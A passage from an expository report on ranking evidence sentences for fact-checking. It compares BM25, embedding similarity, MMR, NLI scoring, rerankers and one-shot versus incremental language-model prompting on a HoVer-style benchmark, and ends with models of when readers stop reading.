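In this formula, g(k) is the benefit from the document at position k, T(k) is the expected time to reach it, and D(t) is the share of users still searching after t seconds. Smucker and Clarke calibrated the measure with a study of real users. The result is easier to interpret than an MRR because, as Clarke (2013) notes in *Time-Biased Gain*, it comes in units such as the number of relevant documents a user sees.

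The measure would apply naturally to fact-checking. Readers benefit only once the evidence is sufficient, so the score would be the share of readers still reading then. Suppose that a sentence takes five seconds to read and half the remaining readers give up every minute. Then 84% would still be reading at an MSR of 3, but only 10% at an MSR of 40. The other 90% would leave without an answer, although such a long search hardly affects the MRR.

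### What a count of sentences leaves out

Counting sentences is an imprecise measure of effort because sentences differ in length. Two of the sufficient sets for the national service claim contain two sentences each, but one has 59 words and the other 34. The first is longer because its sentence about the National Service Act opens with a long clause on the Cold War. At four words a second, it takes about 15 seconds to read, compared with about 9 for the other.

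Evidence sentences also differ in how much thought they require. Kamoi and colleagues examined 50 claims from each of several collections and found that 68% of those in WiCE required some inference from the evidence, compared with 24% in FEVER. A sentence count gives equal weight to a sentence that restates the claim and one that proves it only after some reasoning.

Ranking can make a sentence harder to understand by separating it from its neighbours. In one example from the benchmark, the claim is about a Georgia Tech football season under the coach Bill Lewis. A candidate sentence mentions that Lewis lost his job after eight games but doesn't name the season, which a reader would normally learn from the page title. Thorne and colleagues allowed annotators to use page titles to work out such references but did not record when they did so. An evidence set may therefore have been enough for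 the annotator but not for a reader who sees only the sentences. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attaches the page and section titles to every piece of evidence as context and doesn't count them as evidence, although a reader still has to read them.

The order of evidence within a sufficient set doesn't affect the MSR either. Someone who first reads that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis has no reason to care until the next sentence connects the band to *Telos*. Alt and colleagues leave coherent ordering to future work because the collections contain no information about it.

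The experiment with human readers recorded each verdict and the number of sentences read, but not the time. Time matters because the ranked version revealed one sentence at a time, and readers had to decide after each whether to click for another. Those decisions take time, so reading three sentences with a pause after each might take longer than reading four in one block.

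## How do similarity methods and language models order the sentences?

One-shot ranking orders all the candidate sentences in a single pass, while incremental ranking chooses them one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. The difference hardly matters when one sentence can settle the claim, but it matters more for the *Telos* claim because sentence 3 is useful only to someone who knows that the album is by Forevermore.

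### Counting shared words

BM25, a formula that search engines have used for decades, scores a sentence by the words it shares with the claim, ignoring their order and meaning. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a theory of how likely a document is to be relevant. The score is

the sum, over all shared words w, of idf(w) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × l / L)).

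Here f is the number of times w occurs in the sentence, l is the sentence's length, L is the average length of the candidates, and k and b are constants, often about 1.2 and 0.75. The weight idf(w) is higher for rarer words. If n of N candidates contain the word, the weight is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). For a sentence of average length that contains each shared word once, the score is the sum of those words' weights. Among 34 candidates, a word that occurs in only one sentence adds 3.1 to the score, and a word that occurs in half of them adds 0.7.

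Sentence 1 of the *Telos* evidence scores well because it contains the rare word "Telos". Sentence 3 shares little more than "formed" with the claim, so a sentence about another band from New York City would rank above it. The problem gets worse when the claim and the evidence are in different languages. *Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (Schreieder, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) searched 10,000 scientific papers for the sources of social media claims in English, German and French. Translating the claims into English first improved BM25's results.

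BM25 needs no trained model and little computation, so researchers still use it. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026), for example, orders each pool of evidence once with BM25 and once with a small trained reranker.

### Comparing embeddings

The similarity method of Alt and colleagues ranks sentences by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the claim's, so a sentence can rank high without sharing any words with the claim. The method also doesn't need to predict the verdict. A refuting sentence can rank as high as a supporting one because, for example, "formed in Indianapolis" is close in meaning to "formed in New York City".

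*Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters* (Schuster, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a sentence that is close to the claim but isn't evidence for or against it, because it only says that the author will later discuss whether the claim is true. Duplicates also get similar scores, so sentence 5 is likely to be ranked next to sentence 1.

Evidence about something the claim doesn't name tends to rank too low. Kumar (2026), in *Verification Without Sufficiency*, measured this with questions and paragraphs instead of claims and sentences. One question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. A paragraph about the film identifies her as Shirley Temple, and a paragraph about Temple gives the position, but the question doesn't name Temple. Across 543 questions of this type, the paragraph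 that supplied the link outscored an irrelevant one about 93% of the time, and the paragraph with the answer did so about 80% of the time. When questions named the subjects of both paragraphs, each outscored an irrelevant one 97% of the time. Three different embedding models showed the same bias, so it probably comes from the wording of the questions.

In the incremental version, the program first picks the sentence closest to the claim. It then averages each remaining candidate's embedding with those of the sentences already chosen, and picks the candidate whose average is closest to the claim. Gao, Deng and Zhang (2024), in *Vector Retrieval with Similarity and Diversity*, study the same rule with sums instead of averages. The cosines are the same because a sum and an average point in the same direction. They show that the rule encourages variety. If the first sentence lies to one side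 of the claim, a sentence on the other side will usually bring the average closer to the claim than one that repeats the first.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, sentence A lies 20 degrees to one side of the claim and comes first. Sentence B nearly repeats it, at 22 degrees on the same side. Sentences C and D lie on the other side, at 30 and 60 degrees. The table shows how different rules score the candidates for second place, with each rule's winner in bold. The last three columns show maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which depends on a setting called λ.

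| Candidate | Cosine with the claim | Cosine after averaging with A | MMR, λ = 0.9 | MMR, λ = 0.7 | MMR, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | **0.93** | 0.93 | **0.73** | 0.35 | −0.04 |
| C | 0.87 | **1.00** | 0.72 | **0.41** | 0.11 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.30 | **0.16** |

One-shot ranking puts B second, while averaging puts C second. But averaging also scores D above B, even though D has little to do with the claim. Ranking D above B does no harm if B only repeats A, but embeddings can't reliably distinguish a repetition from a new fact in similar words. The program compares each average only with the claim, so sharing the name Forevermore with sentence 1 doesn't raise sentence 3's score.

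### Subtracting repetition

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed subtracting redundancy explicitly. At each step, their method picks the unused sentence s with the highest value of

λ × similarity(s, claim) − (1 − λ) × the highest similarity between s and any sentence already chosen.

The method is ordinary ranking by similarity when λ = 1, and counts only the difference from the chosen sentences when λ = 0. In the table, lowering λ from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the sentence chosen second from B to C and then to D. Gao and colleagues criticise this sensitivity because the best λ varies from case to case and is not known in advance. Carbonell and Goldstein meant users to adjust λ themselves, starting at about 0.3 to survey a topic and then raising it to about 0.7 to focus on the most important parts.

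MMR's penalty for similarity suits someone exploring the news better than someone checking a claim. The two halves of a proof often resemble each other because they share the name that connects them. Sentences 1 and 3 both mention Forevermore, and MMR penalizes sentence 3 for this as if it were repetition.

The program in *PC-SubMax* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shortens prompts for language models and addresses both repetition and missing links. It gives sentences higher scores for relevance, new words and variety. After a first sentence, an exact copy adds 0.41 to the variety score, while a sentence with an unrelated embedding adds 0.69. For questions that require several facts, the program also gives a bonus to sentences that become more relevant once an earlier sentence has introduced a name. With *Telos*, adding sentence 1 to the claim would introduce Forevermore and so raise the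 score of sentence 3. The program selects sentences within a length limit and then restores their original order, but one could use the order of selection as a ranking.

### Scoring support and refutation

Alt and colleagues adapt their inference method from Schuster and colleagues. It has four steps:

1. An NLI model reads each sentence with the claim and estimates how strongly the sentence supports it and how strongly it refutes it.
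2. The program takes the two most supporting and the two most refuting sentences and joins them into two texts, one with the supporting sentences first and one with the refuting sentences first.
3. The model scores both texts. The program averages the scores and keeps the stronger label, "support" or "refute".
4. The program sorts all the sentences by their original score for that label.

A mistake in step 3 affects the whole ranking. If the program chooses "support" for a false claim, the sentences that refute it tend to rank lower.

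Step 1 can cause a relevant sentence to be ranked too low even when its label is correct. Sentence 3 says that Forevermore formed in Indianapolis, which implies nothing about *Telos*, so "neutral" is the correct label. But irrelevant sentences are also neutral, so small differences between low scores determine whether sentence 3 ranks fourth or thirtieth.

Kumar measured how far such scores fall on questions that require two paragraphs, using statements that already contained the right answer. The NLI model gave these statements an average probability of 10% when it had only one of the needed paragraphs and 56% when it had both. The difference wasn't due to longer text, since a needed paragraph joined to an irrelevant one reached only 13%, although these pairs were longer on average than pairs of needed paragraphs.

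Schuster and colleagues acknowledged that scoring sentences separately doesn't handle proofs of this kind. They rarely saw the problem in their own material, such as contracts and Wikipedia introductions, where most sentences made sense alone. The problem matters more in the benchmark used by Alt and colleagues, where about two thirds of the claims need at least two sentences.

One remedy is to test each sentence against a narrower question. Kumar tried this on a collection with prewritten sub-questions. When the model judged paragraphs against the whole question, a paragraph needed for a later step outscored the others only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. With the right sub-question, the figure rose to 84%. When a language model wrote the sub-question, the figure was 64% if that model could see the top-ranked paragraph and 53% if it couldn't. In the *Telos* case, the useful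 sub-question is where Forevermore formed, and only someone who has seen sentence 1 or sentence 5 can ask it, which is a good reason to rank incrementally.

Alt and colleagues also tried an incremental NLI ranking, which joins the sentences as it selects them. It did slightly worse than the one-shot version, which they attribute to the model's training on single sentences. Kumar's results suggest that joined text can still help if the first choice is right. Kumar's selector makes that choice with embeddings, then joins each remaining candidate to it and tests the pair with an NLI model. The first choice was a needed paragraph for 92% of questions in one collection, but only 78% in another with twice as many candidates. Even so, a language model answered no more questions correctly with the selector's paragraphs than with the top five unfiltered.

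### Comparing sentences with a reranker

*ReasonRank-7B*, the reranker in Alt and colleagues' comparison, reads several sentences together, so it can in principle detect that sentences 1 and 3 belong together. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) built it from an open language model with seven billion parameters. For each training example, a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, picked out relevant passages and wrote a ranking with reasons. They first trained the smaller model to imitate about 13,000 of these examples, then rewarded it for good rankings. The training queries included web searches and questions about science, programming and mathematics, but not claims to be checked.

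The reranker writes out its reasoning, followed by the sentence numbers in order. Lists of more than 20 usually require a sliding window. The program ranks the last 20 passages, moves the window up ten places, ranks the 20 passages now in it, and repeats this until it reaches the top of the list. The best ten passages from each window are ranked again in the next one. *Rank-without-GPT* (2023) found that many relevant passages stay near their original position because they move up only within one or two windows.

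Liu and colleagues give an example in which the order with the higher NDCG separates two relevant passages. Ranking them first and eleventh in a window gives an NDCG of 0.61, while ranking them ninth and tenth gives 0.36, but only the second order moves both passages on to the next window. They therefore also rewarded the model for keeping relevant passages in the top ten. Keeping both passages matters when a claim needs two sentences as evidence, because either one alone may be useless.

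Alt and colleagues use a different window, which holds 20 sentences. The model repeatedly identifies the weakest sentence, and the program replaces it with the next unseen one. When no unseen sentences remain, the model ranks the final 20. An average FEVER claim has too few candidates to need replacements, but a claim with 34 candidates needs 14.

The order in which sentences enter the window can affect the result. If sentence 3 enters early and the sentences linking Forevermore to *Telos* enter late, the model may drop sentence 3 before the linking sentences show that it is relevant. The final ranking contains only the 20 remaining sentences, so a reader would never see sentence 3 unless the program added the dropped sentences at the end.

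ReasonRank has no obvious incremental version because it learned to rank sentences by comparing them with one another, not to pick them one at a time.

### Rerankers for claims

Several rerankers from 2026 score evidence for checking claims. *RIGOURATE* (2026), which measures exaggeration in scientific writing, trains rerankers to assess whether a document supports a claim. The training data includes about 342,000 labelled pieces of text and a smaller number of images. A fact-checker would also need the reranker to detect evidence that refutes the claim.

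Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *HNR-DAC*, check claims against a single cited paper. Almost every paragraph in such a paper shares some of the claim's vocabulary, so general similarity is a poor guide. They use a base reranker to find the 15 wrong paragraphs that it scores highest, then train it to put the right paragraph above them by minimising

loss = −ln( exp(right score) / (exp(right score) + the sum of exp(wrong score) over the 15 wrong paragraphs) ).

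If all 16 paragraphs have the same score, the loss is ln 16, or about 2.8. It approaches zero as the correct paragraph's score rises above the others. Models trained with these difficult paragraphs ranked correct evidence first much more often than models trained with randomly chosen ones. When a claim has several correct paragraphs, training treats each as correct on its own, so the model can learn to give a high score to a paragraph that contains only part of the proof. But the model scores each paragraph separately, so it can't detect when two correct paragraphs repeat each other.

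Schreieder and colleagues first use embedding similarity to narrow the 10,000 papers to 100, which a reranker then reorders. To save computation, they give only the top ten to a large language model, which considers them together and picks the one that best supports the claim. That paper moves to first place, and the others stay in order. This last step corrects only the first place, so it would help little with a claim that needs two sources.

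### Prompting a general language model

The one-shot prompt of Alt and colleagues gives a language model the claim and the numbered candidate sentences, with instructions to rank them by "how directly and clearly they relate to the factual statement". The model returns the number and full text of every sentence in ranked order. If any sentence is missing, the program tries again, up to five attempts in total, then adds any sentences still missing to the end in their original order.

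According to the prompt, a related sentence provides evidence "without requiring inference". This criterion works for claims that one sentence can settle, but taken literally, it counts against sentence 3, which refutes the *Telos* claim only by inference from another sentence.

The incremental method uses two prompts. The first asks the model to pick the one sentence with the clearest evidence. The second gives the model the list again, along with the text of the sentences already used, and asks it to choose one more that relates directly and explicitly to the claim "when combined with the 'used' sentences". The program repeats the second prompt until it has ranked all the sentences. The model answers only with a number each time, so it can't lose sentences while copying them out.

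However, a wrong choice can't be undone. The ranking also stops if the model fails to choose a sentence in five attempts, and the program then adds all the remaining sentences in their original order. A failure at the second step would leave all but one sentence unranked.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before answering, often failed in this way. For a claim about the director of *Despicable Me 2*, it discussed three relevant sentences in detail without choosing one. Alt and colleagues got it to choose more consistently by requiring a structured answer, but the rankings became worse overall. The model's results in their comparison therefore partly reflect the original order of the sentences.

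The second prompt also doesn't have the model work out what remains unproved. It forbids choosing the same sentence twice, but not choosing another sentence with the same information. The selection prompt in *S2G-RAG* (2026), a system for answering questions that require several facts, includes a list of missing facts and tells the model to prioritise sentences that supply them. After sentence 1, such a list could include the place where Forevermore formed. The prompt also tells the model to prefer sentences that make sense alone and allows it to add a neighbouring sentence for context. This might help with the Georgia Tech evidence, where one sentence doesn't name the season. However, a wrong entry in the list would lead the model to look for the wrong sentence.

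### One claim, six rankings

Alt and colleagues show how each method ranks the evidence for the claim about national service. Sentence 9 (the National Service Act) and sentence 14 (the first call-up notice) concern the start of the scheme, and sentence 18 concerns its end. To settle the claim, the reader needs sentence 18 and either 9 or 14, so in each row they can stop once they have read 18 and one of the other two.

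| Method | Position of sentence 9 or 14, whichever comes first | Position of sentence 18 |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot similarity | 8th | 2nd |
| Incremental similarity | 6th | 4th |
| One-shot NLI | 14th | 2nd |
| ReasonRank-7B | 1st | 4th |
| One-shot language model | 1st | 5th |
| Incremental language model | 1st | 4th |

The NLI ranking puts the sentence about the end of the scheme second, but the reader then has to go through eleven more before reaching one about its beginning. Sentence 9 isn't among the first 14, as one would expect if the NLI model labels a sentence neutral when it supplies only half of a proof.

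The incremental language model also makes the mistake of following sentence 9 with sentence 14, although both concern the start of the scheme and the reader still needs information about its end. A prompt that listed the missing facts might have led the model to choose sentence 18 earlier. This is only one claim, so it illustrates the methods' weaknesses but doesn't show how common they are.

### What a ranking costs to compute

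The table compares the work needed to rank 34 candidates, the average for HoVer. It counts a sentence each time a model reads it, and assumes that no attempt fails and that ReasonRank produces a new ranking after each replacement.

| Method | Model runs | Sentences read in total |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity, one-shot or incremental | 35 | 34 |
| One-shot NLI | 36 | 42 |
| ReasonRank-7B | 15 | 300 |
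| One-shot language model | 1 | 34 |
| Incremental language model | up to 34 | up to 1,717 |

Some model runs take more computation than others. Embedding and NLI models typically have a few hundred million parameters, compared with seven billion for ReasonRank-7B and 235 billion for the larger Qwen3 model, of which 22 billion are active at a time. A program can compute the sentence embeddings before anyone enters a claim and reuse them for later claims. Incremental similarity needs more arithmetic than the one-shot version but no extra model runs. An NLI model has to process every sentence again for each new claim, though it can process many in parallel.

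ReasonRank also writes its reasoning for each of the 15 rankings. *QReason* (2026) found that much of this reasoning concerns the query and hardly changes from one window to the next. It therefore adds this general reasoning to the query once, then passes the expanded query to a reranker that writes no reasoning. The same approach could save work with claims, since the facts needed to check a claim don't depend on which 20 sentences are in the window.

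The incremental language model reads about fifty times as many sentences as the one-shot version because every prompt contains the full list plus the sentences already used. The price difference is smaller because the one-shot prompt makes the model write out all 34 sentences, and providers usually charge more for output text than for input text. If output text costs four times as much as input text, the incremental ranking costs roughly ten times as much as the one-shot ranking.

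A live system wouldn't have to finish the ranking. If a reader stops after three sentences, the program needs only three calls, in which the model processes 105 sentences in total. At the same prices, this would cost less than a complete one-shot ranking. The program could also choose the next sentence while the reader is still on the current one, which would shorten the wait but add one unnecessary call when the reader stops.

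## How many sentences must a reader get through with each method?

Alt and colleagues ranked the evidence for their 1,000 claims with each of these methods and had the simulated reader read down each resulting list. The average claim has 27 candidate sentences, and two are enough to settle it. For the main comparison, they used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open Qwen3-235B.

| Method | MRR | Success rate | NDCG | Lowest possible average reading, in sentences |
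|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot similarity | 0.47 | 32.4% | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| Incremental similarity | 0.49 | 33.5% | 0.79 | 4.3 |
| One-shot NLI | 0.31 | 22.5% | 0.57 | about 8 |
| Incremental NLI | 0.29 | 22.3% | 0.55 | about 10 |
| ReasonRank-7B | 0.67 | 55.1% | 0.89 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o, incremental | 0.75 | 62.9% | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, one-shot | 0.71 | 60.0% | 0.91 | 3.1 |
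| Qwen3-235B, incremental | 0.75 | 62.4% | 0.92 | 2.8 |

The last column is calculated from the published scores, which don't include the average number of sentences read. Each figure is a minimum, made up of the two sentences the reader needs and the least extra reading consistent with the MRR and the success rate. The true averages are higher because some searches are very long. But even at twice the minimum, a reader using one of the language models would skip about four fifths of the candidates.

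Some of the gaps between methods are small enough to be due to chance. The standard error, which indicates how much a score would vary with another sample of claims, is about 0.01 for MRR and 1.5 percentage points for the success rate. GPT-4o's MRR gain of 0.06 from ranking incrementally is much larger than the standard error. Qwen3's gain of 0.04 is probably real too, although its success rate rose by only 2.4 points. The gain of 0.02 for similarity is doubtful, and so is one-shot GPT-4o's lead over ReasonRank, a far smaller model.

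The incremental method does not improve NDCG for GPT-4o and raises it by 0.01 for Qwen3. NDCG penalizes extra sentences only lightly, so it could fail to reflect an improvement that shows up in MRR. The evidence for incremental ranking therefore comes from MRR and the success rate, which are closer to what a reader experiences.

### Why variety helps similarity so little

Incremental similarity favours sentences that differ from those already chosen, which should help when candidates repeat each other. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such repetition. A question required one article about the 1925 Birthday Honours, a British list of awards, and another about King George V. Ranking by similarity filled the first five places with honours lists from five different years, leaving out the article about the king.

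Such cases were uncommon. Brouillette and colleagues picked five passages for each question in HotpotQA, the dataset HoVer's claims derive from, and measured what share of the needed articles these included. Plain similarity found 78.7%. Maximal marginal relevance, which subtracts a penalty for repetition, found 78.0% with a very light penalty and 58.6% when relevance and repetition had equal weight. It did better than plain similarity only after they filled the pools with near-copies of existing passages. Plain similarity then found 52.6%, while maximal marginal relevance found 74.6% at its best penalty setting.

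The averaging method that Alt and colleagues used has no explicit penalty, so these figures don't apply to it directly, but they do suggest why it made so little difference. HoVer records only one sufficient set per claim, so the candidates probably contain few duplicates of the decisive sentences. The benefit could be larger for a fact-checker whose search returns the same agency report from ten news sites.

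### Claims that need several sentences

The averages combine easy and hard claims. The next table gives the MRR separately for claims whose smallest sufficient set has one sentence, two sentences, or three or more. Each group makes up about a third of the benchmark.

| Method | One sentence | Two sentences | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot similarity | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Incremental similarity | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
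| One-shot NLI | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| ReasonRank-7B | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, one-shot | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o, incremental | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-235B, one-shot | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-235B, incremental | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.52 |

The choice of method matters least when one sentence is enough to check a claim. The language models nearly always put that sentence first. Ranking by similarity does fairly well, scoring 0.74, which means reading at least half an extra sentence per claim, compared with at least an eighth for the best methods. Someone who checks mostly simple claims might accept the extra reading because ranking by similarity takes almost no computation.

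When a proof has three or more sentences, the score for similarity drops to 0.19, which means at least four extra sentences per claim. The best score any method reaches is 0.52, which still means at least about one extra sentence. Part of the decline is unavoidable, because a longer proof has more sentences to misplace and a single misplaced sentence delays the whole proof.

For long proofs, the NLI model's ranking seems to be hardly better than a random order. Randomly shuffling 34 candidates, three of them necessary, would give an expected reciprocal rank of about 0.047, and the NLI ranking scores 0.05. The comparison is inexact because the benchmark's claims vary in their number of candidates. Alt and colleagues attribute the poor result to the low scores that the model gives to partial proofs.

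The breakdown also shows that incremental ranking helps GPT-4o more when a claim needs several sentences of evidence. It adds 0.02 when one sentence is enough, 0.09 when the claim needs two and 0.07 when it needs more. This is expected if the method works by finding complementary sentences, since a one-sentence proof has nothing to complement. *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores* (Song and Lee, 2026) reports a similar pattern for questions. Song and Lee trained a model to score whole groups of passages, and its advantage over scoring passages separately grew with the number of steps between the question and the evidence.

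### The long tail

The simulated reader can settle most claims within three sentences, but some claims take ten or more, even with the best method. Few of these long searches are necessary, because about 87% of the benchmark's claims have a sufficient set of three sentences or fewer. The largest minimal set has only six or nine sentences (the paper gives both figures in different passages).

Alt and colleagues plotted the share of claims settled against the number of sentences read. With the language models, readers can settle a good number of additional claims with each sentence up to about the sixth, after which the gains become small. A reader who is still undecided at that point should therefore expect to read many more sentences, and Alt and colleagues point out that many people would give up first. After the sixth sentence, the program might offer a new search or show the best sentences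 in their original paragraphs, instead of continuing down a list that is probably flawed.

Outside the benchmark, the longest searches would be even longer, because some lists of candidates would not contain enough evidence to settle the claim. Every benchmark claim has a sufficient set among its candidates, so the simulated reader always finishes. Pavlíček and colleagues searched all of Wikipedia for evidence on 128 claims that it could settle, and collected up to 40 short passages per claim. For 17 of the claims (13%), those passages didn't include a complete set of the annotated evidence. The passages for some of the 17 may have included other sufficient evidence, but for the rest, a reader could not have settled the claim from the passages in any order.

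### The national service claim

For the claim about compulsory national service, which needs two sentences, the table divides the unnecessary sentences into those that belong to one of the claim's three sufficient sets and those that belong to none.

| Method | Evidence suffices at sentence | Unnecessary, from a sufficient set | Unnecessary, from no set | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental language model | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 |
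| ReasonRank-7B | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| One-shot language model | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Incremental similarity | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.20 |
| One-shot similarity | 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.14 |
| One-shot NLI | 14 | 1 | 11 | 0.08 |

The unneeded sentences that the incremental language model selects either repeat earlier evidence or form part of an alternative proof. The other methods also select sentences that are on topic but prove nothing, and these make up nearly all the unneeded sentences in the NLI ranking. MRR does not distinguish between redundant sentences and ones that prove nothing, although a redundant sentence might make a hesitant reader more confident.

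None of the six rankings counts as a success. The claim is also harder than most, as each method scores below its own average for two-sentence claims (incremental GPT-4o averages 0.73 on such claims). Alt and colleagues picked the example because it needs more than one sentence and has several sufficient sets, which brings out differences between the methods. It therefore doesn't show how much reading a claim typically requires.

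### Reasoning models

Alt and colleagues then compared eight models, all with the incremental method. They used only half of the claims because the commercial models were expensive to run.

| Model | MRR | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 0.88 | 79.4% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 0.87 | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.83 | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.83 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 73.0% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.80 | 70.0% |
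| GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (reasoning) | 0.63 | 52.6% |

These scores aren't comparable with those in the first table because they cover only half the claims, and this half probably contains more of the easy ones. GPT-4o scores 0.83 here but 0.75 on all the claims, so it must have scored only about 0.67 on the other half. A random split would hardly ever produce such a difference. Scores within this table are comparable, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 beats GPT-4o by 0.05, several times the standard error. On the full benchmark, o3 would presumably score well below the 0.88 it scores here.

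The small difference between o3 and o3-mini suggests that a cheaper reasoning model can perform nearly as well. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports a related result for rerankers, whose rankings improve less and less as their reasoning gets longer. Some of these rerankers write thousands of tokens per query, so shorter reasoning would also shorten the reader's wait.

Qwen3-235B-Thinking is the exception, but it failed to choose a sentence so often that its score is a poor measure of how well it judges evidence. The model's ordinary version followed the output instructions and scored 0.83.

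Alt and colleagues tested the reasoning models only with the incremental method, so the comparison doesn't show whether these models need it. A reasoning model could work out which facts are missing before answering, then rank the whole list accordingly. If o3 did as well in one pass, the repeated calls would be unnecessary.

### Newer models

These models all date from 2024 and 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Results for newer models come from related tasks, not this benchmark, so they give only a rough idea of what has changed.

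Yan, Murawaki and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Re³Rank*. They gave two recent OpenAI models, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna, a question and 50 passages, and had each model list the ten most useful in a single pass. The questions came from nine collections, covering Wikipedia, novels and long conversations. They measured what share of the relevant passages among the 50 reached the top three.

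Embedding similarity placed about 62% of the relevant passages in the top three, and ReasonRank-32B, a larger relative of the reranker in Alt and colleagues' comparison, placed 72%. GPT-6-luna reached 78% and GPT-6.1-sol 79%. The methods rank in the same order as before, with similarity well behind. Even the strongest model left about a fifth of the relevant passages outside the top three, partly because some questions have more than three.

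The new models also had better instructions. Alt and colleagues prompted for evidence that needs no inference, while Yan and colleagues' prompt explicitly covers facts needed for one step of an answer, such as a passage that identifies a person whom the question only describes. In the *Telos* example, that wording would favour both the sentence that names Forevermore and the one that gives the place where the band formed. Some of the improvement over older rerankers may therefore come from the prompt rather than the model.

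Yan and colleagues also built a much smaller ranker that came close to these results. One copy of a four-billion-parameter model reads the question and the passages and writes out its reasoning. A second copy then scores each passage by attention, which measures how strongly the model draws on the passage when it processes that reasoning. The ranker put 77% of the relevant passages in the top three and took less than a second per question when it processed 50 questions together.

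To find out why the reasoning helps, they replaced it with other text. With the question alone, the figure was 75.3%. Adding every name mentioned in the reasoning made no difference. Adding only those of the names that the question required but left out raised it to 77.8%, slightly more than the full reasoning did. Picking those names required the answer key, which a working system wouldn't have. But the result fits incremental ranking, in which the first sentence can supply such a name.

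Results were weaker in a test with actual claims. In *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence*, Monajatipoor, Mohaghegh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 check 300 biomedical claims from SciFact and identify the sentences that settled each one. They scored its choices with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 when the model picks exactly the annotators' sentences. A plain prompt scored 54.5. The best version scored 64.8 with a prompt that included eight solved examples. Each example gave a summary of the evidence, the verdict and the sentences that experts had chosen.

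Like other scores for a fixed selection, these don't translate into a number of sentences read. Naming one wrong sentence before the right one lowers a model's precision, but reading that extra sentence in a ranked list takes a person a few seconds. Still, the model's verdicts improved with the evidence. They were correct for 70% of claims with the plain prompt, 81% with the best version, and 91% when Monajatipoor and colleagues gave the model the experts' own sentences.

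## Can readers tell when they have seen enough?

Unlike the simulated reader, a real reader has to judge when the evidence is sufficient. Stopping too early risks a wrong verdict, while over-reading, or reading on after seeing enough, wastes the effort that the ranking was meant to save.

### A simple stopping model

Suppose a reader has no idea whether a claim is true, so the odds are even. Suppose also that each sentence they read is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each sentence multiplies the odds by 3. After n sentences, the odds are 3ⁿ to 1 and the probability that the claim is true is 3ⁿ / (3ⁿ + 1). The reader needs two sentences to be 90% sure and four to be at least 98% sure.

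That assumes every sentence supports the same verdict. Suppose instead that three in four sentences support the correct verdict and one in four supports the wrong one. Each sentence for one side cancels a sentence for the other, so a reader who wants 90% confidence has to continue until one side leads by two sentences. This takes 3.2 sentences on average and leads to a wrong verdict 10% of the time. A reader who wants 98% confidence needs a lead of four, which takes 7.8 sentences on average and leads to a wrong verdict about 1% of the time.

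The sentences must also be independent. If the second sentence comes from the same agency report as the first, it adds nothing, and the odds should stay at 3 to 1. A reader who multiplies by 3 again will feel 90% sure on evidence that justifies only 75%.

The model fails when a proof has several steps. For a reader who has never heard of Forevermore, neither sentence 1 nor sentence 3 alone changes the odds that the *Telos* claim is true, but together they settle it. The table assumes that these two sentences come first.

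| Sentences read | Confidence if each sentence triples the odds | Confidence in the right verdict on *Telos* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | about 99% |
| 3 | 96% | about 99% |
| 4 | 99% | about 99% |

With *Telos*, the cautious reader and the less cautious one stop at the same sentence, because confidence jumps past both thresholds at once. This should make it easier to know when to stop. But before the jump, confidence is a poor measure of progress. After sentence 1, the reader has half the proof but is no surer than before, so someone who expects each sentence to help may give up. Readers can judge their progress better by asking which link in the proof is still missing.

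### How sure people want to be

In *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, Hausmann and Läge (2008) use the term "desired level of confidence" for the confidence at which a person stops looking for evidence. They measured it with a betting game. In each race, participants chose among four horses and could uncover up to seven tips, one at a time. Each tip had beside it the number of correct predictions its source had made in the last 100 races. A tip cost 30 francs of play money, and a correct bet won 300.

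Hausmann and Läge used 51 races to estimate how reliable a first tip had to be before each of the 22 participants would bet on it without buying another. These thresholds ranged from 52% to 88% and averaged 73%. They then gave each person 20 more races, half with a first tip above that person's threshold and half with one below it. The threshold correctly predicted whether the person would stop in 91% of cases, compared with 49% for a rule that people always stop after one tip and 51% for a rule that they always buy more.

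Because the races were split evenly above and below the threshold, neither fixed rule could do much better than half. The test also left out tips within three percentage points of the threshold, where people would probably have been least consistent. Still, the result is good evidence that people differ in how sure they want to be and that each person is fairly consistent. It is less informative about whether they can judge the strength of evidence, because the game displayed the reliability of every tip, while sentences from a source come with no such number.

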